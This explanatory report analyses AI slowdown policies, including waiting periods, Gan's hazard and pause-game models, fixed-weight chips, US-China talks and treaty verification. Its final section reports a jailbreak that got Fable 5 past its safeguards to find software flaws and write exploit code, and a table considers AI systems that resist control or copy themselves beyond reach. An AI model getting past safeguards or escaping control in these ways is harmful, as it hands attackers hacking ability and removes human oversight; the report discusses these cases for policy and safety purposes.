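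Outsiders can't confirm either step. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. But in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts that this makes it likely the company postponed something. It is harder to know whether the company would have started in November.

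### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

In his reply, Mowshowitz notes that the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. If Amodei would still oppose it, he would have to justify that with the other two reasons alone. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain in the essay why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it wasn't.

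Mowshowitz is right that this is the gap in the argument. Waiting does delay the benefits, and Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also warn against deciding lightly to slow down when AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. But the benefits justify going ahead only if the risk is low enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risk "very small", while the AI Futures Project puts it at around 40% even under good American regulation. If the AI Futures Project is closer to the truth, Amodei's condition for stopping might already be met.

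Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts they would bind an unwilling company. Meta or xAI could write a risk report that technically met the law's requirements but revealed little. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. He also says evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies are protecting trade secrets. The AI Futures Project's rules have the same weakness, since auditors with limited access can't reliably check compute use or tell safety work from capability research.

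### How much delay a waiting period produces

A 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by more than 60 days, because each model would start contributing later to the research behind the next one and the delays would add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's proposal into the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days.

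The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a model 60 days older is a little over two points behind.

If the delay grows steadily with the length of the wait, the two results imply that a 90-day wait would delay development by about six months. A one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and a two-year delay would require about a year. On this estimate, Amodei's speed limit falls well short of the extra year or two he hopes for, although his other principles might add some time. The economist Li Gan finds a much smaller effect from a similar rule. In his model for comparing pacing rules, companies would have to use AI models 21 months old to delay development by a year. The two calculations measure delay slightly differently,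 but their results are far enough apart that a government should treat any promised number of months as very uncertain.

### A pause built into the chips

The ten-year pause that Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed, the "hardwired pause", would rely on chips that can only run approved models.

One way to make a chip that can run an AI model but not train one is to build the model's weights into its circuits during manufacture. Training requires changing the weights, and an ordinary AI chip can do this because it reads them from rewritable memory. If the weights are fixed, the model can still answer a user's questions, but it can't learn anything new, and the chip can't be used to train a successor.

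This has two advantages over the rules that depend on auditors. The hardware itself would prevent most training while customers kept using AI, so inspectors wouldn't have to read a company's research records to learn what its chips were doing. It would also limit compute overhang. During an ordinary pause, companies can keep buying chips that can train models, and the AI Futures Project worries that a stock of unused chips could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. That stock would be much smaller if factories had spent the decade making chips that can't train.

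The main difficulty is that the world already has millions of chips that can train models, many times the number that a run like Astra's needs. Until those chips wore out or their owners gave them up, the pause would need registration and inspection like any other pause. Designing and producing a new kind of chip would also probably take a year or more, so a government with little time to decide would first have to stop training by other means.

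Better methods would also weaken the pause, so Hodak's warning about surveillance matters more in the pause's later years. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. Methods would probably improve more slowly than that, because researchers would have few chips for testing ideas.

Fixed weights also preserve a model's faults. If someone discovers that an approved model helps people make weapons, its owner can add outside filters but can't retrain the model on the chip. Approval would therefore have to be much more careful than for a model that a company can correct the next day. A government that controlled the list of approved models could also favour a company or exclude models that gave answers it disliked.

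A ten-year pause would be expensive to end early. Factories would have to switch back from making fixed-weight chips, and the owners of those chips would lose money. Supporters of a pause may welcome this expense, since it makes the commitment more credible. But if researchers solved the main safety problems in three years, it would also delay the benefits of further AI development.

### How time becomes safety in Gan's model

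The value of any of these delays depends on what safety research achieves in the meantime. Gan models this dependence explicitly for the takeoff period, which begins when AI fully automates software engineering.

Gan assumes that a company moving at full speed uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for research that makes models stronger, and 5% for safety research. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the takeoff lasts 18 months.

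There are two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given strength in use, so it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, so it adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down is therefore not safe in itself. It leaves the step hazard unchanged and exposes people to the state hazard for longer. The benefit comes from safety knowledge, S, which reduces both:

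monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Each additional 0.69 of S halves the hazard. Here speed means the capability gained per month, and it is zero during a pause.

Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to H = 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can happen only once. A 75% probability requires an H of about 1.39. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of that H comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest and the models are strongest.

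Gan estimates how much safety a month of research produces by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to around 40%. He treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which compute also stands still and safety research continues at its usual share. To produce that drop, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months then leave 36% of the original hazard of 1.39, or 0.49. Waiting adds 0.02, bringing the total to 0.51, which corresponds to a 40% risk.

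The same equations can be used to estimate the risk under other delays. The table assumes that each delay comes at the start of the takeoff and that the risk at full speed is still 75%.

| Time gained | Risk with Gan's estimate of safety research | Risk if the research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 37 days (the 14-day wait) | 71% | 73% |
| 126 days (the 60-day wait) | 62% | 69% |
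| 1 year | 40% | 57% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% |

These figures are rough because they assume the whole delay comes at the start, while a waiting period would spread it over the takeoff. They still support part of Amodei's claim. A two-year delay would greatly reduce the risk if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but the proposed waiting period would remove only a small part of it.

### Learning first, then developing

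Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development won't fall too far behind a rival's. He sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for three companies combined, close to the AI Futures Project's 1% each, and allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If every chip did safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17 months. The takeoff and the permitted delay together last 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's estimate, no rule can bring the hazard down to the ceiling within the permitted delay.

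Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of his estimate:

1. For 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't develop stronger models.
2. It then follows its original development schedule, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled, so the research that once took 50% of it now takes only 12.5%.
3. Until the takeoff ends in month 30, the other 87.5% goes to safety research.

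At the lowest productivity for which this works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months. They lose only 13% of the services' value over five years because the later services are projected to be far more valuable. A government that switched off every frontier model for two and a half years would face enormous opposition, so the policy is better understood as a demonstration that the two promises are compatible than as a plan.

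Better knowledge of productivity would greatly reduce the cost of safety. If the regulator could rule out productivity below Gan's estimate, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and 39% of compute could serve customers afterwards. The five-year cost would fall to 4.1%, and the risk would again be 8%.

All of this depends on judgement rather than measurement. The 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the one-year lead come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose other inputs, such as the division of compute, for illustration. In surveys, AI researchers put the risk far lower, with medians of 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and nothing else in the model changed, learning first would reduce it to about 0.6%, with the same burden on customers. Someone who believed the 75% estimate would gladly accept that burden, but at 10% they might not.

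### When slowing down adds danger

In the model, a pacing rule could also do harm. If safety research produced nothing, compute minimums that delayed development by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would spend longer exposed to each AI model. A research lag that gave the same delay would raise it by about 17 percentage points, since most of the extra time would come late in the takeoff, when AI models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project favors the lag partly because it slows a fast takeoff most, but that is an advantage only if researchers use those late months well.

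A year's pause at the very start would lower the risk by about 5 points even if nobody learned anything, because compute would keep growing in the meantime and the company would later pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. The usual worry about compute overhang is the opposite, that faster progress after a pause would raise the risk. The result depends on Gan's assumption that a gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. If sudden jumps are worse, the early pause could also do harm.

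Gan also tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Compute minimums reduced the risk in every case, by 15 to 71 points. Depending on the assumptions, the lag raised the risk by up to 12 points or lowered it by up to 36, and the risk ceiling raised it by up to 24 points or lowered it by up to 74. If a government knows little about how productive safety research is, it therefore has a reason to prefer rules that move compute into that research early.

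### Is early or late delay worth more?

In Gan's basic model, a month of pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

m × A − w

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for that month. At the start of the takeoff, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As development continues, there is less hazard left to prevent and waiting becomes more dangerous. After about month 16, a pause with safety research at its usual share does more harm than good.

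The AI Futures Project and Bostrom prefer to save most of the delay for later, because by then stronger models can help with safety research and researchers can study the dangerous systems directly. In Gan's terms, they expect m to rise. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the compute normally used for capability research goes to safety.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk from the best month |
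|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

Whether it is better to learn first or wait depends on how well safety knowledge is assumed to carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. If it carries over fully, learning first is best even when later research is three times as productive, because early knowledge makes every later model safer. Waiting is clearly better only when later research is more productive and much of the early knowledge no longer works.

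Even then, pausing in the best month instead of the first adds only 3 points, compared with the 45 gained by pausing at all. The later pause still comes early in the growth of capability. At month nine, halfway through the 18 months, capability in Gan's equations is less than a fifth of its final level, and in his basic scenario about 94% of the danger is still ahead.

Bostrom would pause much later, once the most powerful system is ready. That would be extremely dangerous in Gan's model, which counts the danger before launch, while Bostrom's does not. At the end of a full-speed takeoff in Gan's model, just keeping the final AI system in use carries a risk of about 45% in a single month. The actual risk would depend heavily on whether a company could keep such a system isolated.

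The evidence is mixed on whether safety knowledge carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and now applies it to the training of stronger models, so some of what it learned has lasted. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, which suggests that a method can lose part of its value within one generation. Researchers could measure this more directly by developing a safety method on one model, applying it unchanged to the next, and recording how much protection remains.

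A late pause must also still be possible when the time comes. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano doubts that it would be. He thinks that if companies built very powerful systems and then delayed using them, there is a good chance that the systems, or the methods for building them, would leak or be stolen. He would pause progress on frontier AI algorithms now, until security and alignment are ready for the next stage. On this view, time bought early is valuable partly because companies can use it to secure their weights. If the weights aren't secure, a later pause might give the lead to whoever steals them.

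The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin when Gan's takeoff starts. Its members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow down aggressively before then. They accept that waiting is also dangerous, because a government might change its mind, or officials might not agree that AI has automated software engineering until it has passed more dangerous milestones. All of them support a moderate trial of pacing now, preferably by requiring companies to use 5 to 20% of their compute for published safety research. This would delay development only slightly, but it could begin to show how productive that research is.

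## Whether one country can wait while rivals continue

A government can impose pacing rules only on companies within its reach, and companies elsewhere could overtake them. Fear of that outcome can keep every government from pausing, even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

### Why rivals go ahead against their own wishes

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the problem as a game between two countries. Each can pause or advance. A country values survival at 1 and sole control of the strongest AI at a further 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both advance. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, for example, each country gets

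0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

The table shows what one country gets from each combination.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country gets more by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if neither had advanced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two presidents could sincerely want a slower pace and still order their companies to go ahead.

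The result depends on how risky each government thinks it is to advance alone. If that risk were above 34% and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, a government that was sure its rival had paused would pause too, but it would still advance if it expected its rival to advance. The two governments would then only need to trust each other, because neither would gain by cheating. Shared evidence of danger could make an agreement much easier to keep.

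### Rivalry between companies and between countries

Companies face similar incentives, but a single government can change them. If every American company has to slow down, none loses ground to another American company, and a large enough fine makes breaking the rule unprofitable. Competition between these companies is therefore a good argument for regulating them all. OpenAI complained that its September pause had put it at a disadvantage, and Congress could solve that problem by requiring its American competitors to pause too.

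No authority can fine both the United States and China, so an agreement between them lasts only while each prefers it to racing. Each must also be able to respond in time if the other cheats. The main response in Gan's model is to resume development, and how well that works depends on how long it takes to catch up.

### How far behind the rivals are

| Developers | Date of estimate | Basis | Lag behind the frontier |
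|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | January 2026 | Epoch AI's capabilities index, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese | August 2026 | AI Futures Project's judgement | 4 to 8 months |
| Open-weight, any country | October 2025 | Epoch AI's capabilities index, average | About 3 months |
| Institute of Foundation Models (UAE-backed) | 2026 | Its own researcher's estimate | About 6 months |

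Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so the Chinese and open-weight estimates overlap. The lag is shorter for open-weight models, probably in part because they also include American models, such as Meta's Llama series.

At the recent pace of about 14 index points a year, a lag of four to eight months is a gap of roughly five to nine points. All these estimates mainly compare models available outside the companies. If American companies keep stronger models for their own research, the true lag is longer.

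### Why a rival slows down when the leader stops

The time a rival needs to catch up can differ from its lag, which measures how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation, and use techniques that American researchers discovered. If the United States halted, these companies would have less and less left to copy.

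In the simplest version of Gan's model, the rival closes the gap G each month by

a + δ × G

where a is the progress from its own research and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes by copying. If the leader halts, the rival catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the rival copies 13% of what remains and adds 3.5 points of its own. It gains 16.5 points in the first month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But it gains only 10 points a month when half the gap is left, and little more than 3.5 near the end, so it needs about 12 months to catch up.

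Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan infers the share from the AI Futures Project's estimates. If catching up takes 12 months, copying accounts for 94% of the rival's progress when the lag is four months and 58% when it is eight. If a rival six months behind kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in about six months, or 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader. A leader that pauses therefore has roughly four to twelve months before its rival catches up, and a government that counts on the full twelve is assuming that China can make little progress on its own.

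The leader can also slow down without halting. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the rival's own research. Keeping that pace at first takes less than 1% of the leader's compute. But the rival would come so close that the leader would have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

A government can lengthen the catch-up time. In the model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the rival's research capacity adds 1.3 months. This suggests that protecting American models from theft and distillation could be worth more than further limits on chip sales, though Gan doesn't estimate the cost or difficulty of either. Chip limits may also encourage China to become less dependent on American chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary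 Scott Bessent says China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that American companies may sell there, because it is building its own chips. He thinks its chip industry is "probably many years behind".

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Many opponents of an American slowdown believe that the country with the strongest AI will dominate the others. An authoritarian government could use it to break into its rivals' military networks, and to watch its own population so closely that nobody could ever remove it from power. Losing to such a government would be hard to reverse. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks.

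The AI Futures Project replies that the United States can pause for a while without losing its lead and speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. China might also slow down for its own safety. If it doesn't, the experience of regulating American companies would still help set up a later agreement.

Its best reply is that American companies cannot yet keep out government hackers, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company builds one. If American companies spent a slowdown improving their security, the United States could have a larger lead when it matters most.

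The promise to speed up again would be hard to keep. The government would have to know how close China was, including any progress that Chinese companies kept secret, and then restart large training runs in time. If it waited for a Chinese company to release an equal model, it would already have lost the lead.

Gan's simulations also show a problem that keeping the lead doesn't solve. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world during the takeoff period, starting from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic figure of 75% for a single country developing AI at full speed.

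| Policy | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column assumes that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop its development. Without that assumption, an American pause helps very little because, as opponents rightly say, it can't make the AI that China still builds safe. But racing does no better in the table, so these numbers are stronger evidence for an agreement than for racing.

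The choice of domestic rule matters more when a rival races. The risk limit and the research lag both reduce the danger from the leader's own models, but in Gan's example the risk limit raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the research lag raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the rival time to catch up when models are most dangerous. A version of compute minimums, which spreads the delay more evenly, reduces the global risk to 41%. These three figures also assume that the danger ends with the first country to finish.

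People who think developers are unlikely to lose control of AI will reject the 75% starting point. In their view, even a short pause gives up part of a valuable lead for very little added safety. The dispute over China is therefore partly about how dangerous American AI is.

### Why an agreement can run out of time

If both countries pause, neither falls behind the other, and the pause can last longer than the time the trailing country would need to catch up. But each has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. Gan calculates how long such an agreement could last if both countries stopped improving their models for 36 months and kept doing safety research.

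1. Compute keeps growing during the pause and doubles every six months. A rival that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up sooner even though the visible gap hasn't changed. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two.
2. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time. If the other country finds out before the rival has caught up, it resumes development, and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from an open race. Since keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable.
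3. Less time to catch a cheater means more intensive monitoring. If inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of m a month and have w months to do so, the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m × w to be at least 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month.
5. At that rate, inspectors need 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The rival's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on the agreement is no longer worth what it costs to police.

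| Month of the pause | Rival's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement lasts longer if the two countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it. In Gan's takeoff model, this would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, that cut lowers the 10% risk to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating to about 2.6, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

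If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. After that, a cheater no longer has time to catch up before both countries restart as planned, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation is impossible from the start if the rival is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on copying.

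Gan doesn't present these dates as forecasts. He chose the values of survival and control, the probabilities, the costs and a fixed 12 months for catching a cheating leader. No evidence guides the first two. The result changes with the higher risks from his takeoff simulations, because racing is then so dangerous at first that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

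The model also treats a 32% chance of discovery as enough, even though 68% of attempts to cheat would then succeed. A government that feared for its survival would probably demand better odds. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. On the other hand, the model assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it, whereas in Gan's own simulation the paused leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

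In the model, time runs out because both countries keep adding chips that can train models, which shortens the rival's catch-up time. If the agreement also stopped that growth, the catch-up time would fall only if methods improved, and in this example cooperation could last for the whole pause. Negotiators therefore have a strong reason to limit chips as well as training, perhaps with the fixed-weight chips of the hardwired pause.

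### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario for such an agreement, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve under shared rules, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited ones.

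All AI research would also become public. This would make progress harder to hide and let outsiders check safety work, but it would also give China any American methods it hadn't already stolen. The group would accept that drawback in an international agreement but not in a purely American slowdown.

A five-year pause would last more than three times as long as Gan's basic example allows, but the two aren't directly comparable because Plan A begins its pause at a much higher level of capability. The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep either side from racing ahead with its unused chips if the agreement collapsed.

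The date is another weakness. An agreement in 2029 would come two to three years after December 2026, which is early enough if the window stays open for four and a half years but too late if it closes in one or two. If governments needed to pause sooner, without preparation, the group thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could yet verify a less drastic halt.

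### MIRI's proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, wants governments to stop much earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones. Training the earlier example model, with 400 billion weights, would take 36 times that many operations. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

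The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, to be in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at typical efficiency would need about five years to reach the training limit, so an owner of a few unregistered chips could do little with today's methods. The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, since that would let smaller groups of chips do more.

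MIRI's proposed halt requires the leading governments to believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction, find most of the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, and persuade or pressure other countries to join. MIRI's researchers think the treaty could work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. They also warn that better AI methods could make the treaty less effective.

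The research ban is the hardest part to accept. Governments would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish, and an idea for a better training method can fit on a sheet of paper. But without some limit on research, the compute threshold would protect people less each year. Plan A makes research public instead, which lets inspectors follow progress but also spreads it.

### What inspectors would have to see

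| What they must establish | How they could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips each country has | Sales records, factory output, counts in data centres | Smuggled or secretly made chips |
| What declared chips are doing | Devices that record network traffic, software proofs, access to logs | The host country tampers with the equipment |
| Whether secret data centres exist | Power use, satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers | Small sites are hard to find |
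| Whether researchers have found better methods | Public research, interviews, auditors inside companies | Ideas leave few physical traces |

Some software can prove that a chip ran an approved program without revealing the user's data. The AI Futures Project thinks such proofs could work for companies, which are unlikely to tamper with their own chips. A government has the staff and physical access to tamper with its chips, so an international agreement would need stronger checks built into the hardware. Those checks are still largely undeveloped.

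Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a country that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also expose its weaknesses. An inspector in an American data centre could learn how a company trains its models, and an inspector in a Chinese military data centre could learn what to attack in a war. Gan's model includes only the financial cost of monitoring, so it probably makes agreements look easier than they are.

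### What made two earlier treaties checkable

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers each, carrying at most 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Warheads are small and easy to hide, but missile silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to see. The negotiators therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so that the two sides could count missiles instead. The two sides also exchanged data, shared signals from missile tests and inspected each other's bases.

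The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments report how much they make, import and export each year, and scientists can check those reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

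| | START I | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main object counted | Missiles and bombers | Chemicals made and traded |
| Check that doesn't depend on reports | Satellites and inspections | Measurements of the air |
| Number of countries that mattered at first | Two | A few dozen |
| Cost of cheating | The other side could rebuild its forces | Trade restrictions and loss of funding |
| Time to come into force | 12 years from the start of talks | 44 months from the report of the ozone hole |

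An AI agreement could copy START I by counting chips instead of judging how dangerous each model is. But better methods let the same chips train a stronger model, whereas the number of warheads a missile carries stays about the same from year to year. So the limit on chips would have to fall over time, or inspectors would have to look inside the data centres.

The Montreal Protocol's best check has no equivalent for AI, because a secret training run releases nothing that scientists elsewhere can measure. The protocol could also tolerate slow detection. The extra CFC-11 went unreported for more than five years but delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. In Gan's example, inspectors have at most 12 months to find a violation, and less time as the pause goes on. The protocol did give countries a reason to join, by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that stayed out. Countries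 that make advanced chips could do the same by selling only to members, as long as China still needed their chips.

The Montreal Protocol came into force well within four and a half years, while START I took far longer. But the ozone negotiators could show governments measured damage, whereas the main danger from frontier AI is still a forecast. Chemical companies could also make substitutes for most uses of the ozone-depleting chemicals.

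### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have made modest commitments about AI before. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said then that the countries would work on a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

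The talks moved faster in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's foreign ministry called them the China-US AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording".

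Many details remained undecided. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. It also proposed involving more countries.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should take part in every major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that both governments had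 confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue.

Both governments say they want human control of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese state news report in which Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump said that he and Xi both want regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet at the same summit he repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents abroad. Nothing announced up to and including the Shenzhen meeting limits how strong a model either country may train.

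Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gives one reason in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says neither country wants to freeze their current positions, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he still sees talks as a way to build confidence.

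An incident channel would be a useful first step because it could prevent a mistake from becoming a war. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, the White House could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack, but only if it knew about the break-in. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to make their own companies report serious incidents before either could warn the other. Congress has not yet passed such a law, so even this channel depends partly on a decision the United States can make without China.

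## What can be undone once systems are strong

People may not learn that an AI system is dangerous until customers are already using it. At that point, a company can still switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but nobody can collect every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The table lists five kinds of reversal.

| Aim | Who would act | How fast | Main cost | What would make it impossible |
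|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a hosted model | The developer, or a government by order | Hours | Customers lose a service | Someone has stolen or copied the weights |
| Recall published weights | Websites and cloud companies that hold copies | Days, for copies they know about | Honest users lose the model too | A single private copy survives |
| Take chips and knowledge out of use | Governments and chip makers | Months to years | Idle data centres and restricted research | Hidden chips, or methods that need few chips |
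| Give up systems an economy relies on | Companies, public agencies and their staff | Months to years | Lost output and retraining | Nobody left can do the work |
| Regain control of systems that resist | Security teams, data-centre owners, governments | Hours if the system is contained | Other services go down with it | Copies run where nobody can find or reach them |

### Why the government suspended Fable 5

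The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best evidence so far about withdrawing a hosted model. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. A jailbreak that got past all of Fable's safeguards would have given any customer the hacking ability of Mythos, which Anthropic rates above that of all but the most skilled human experts.

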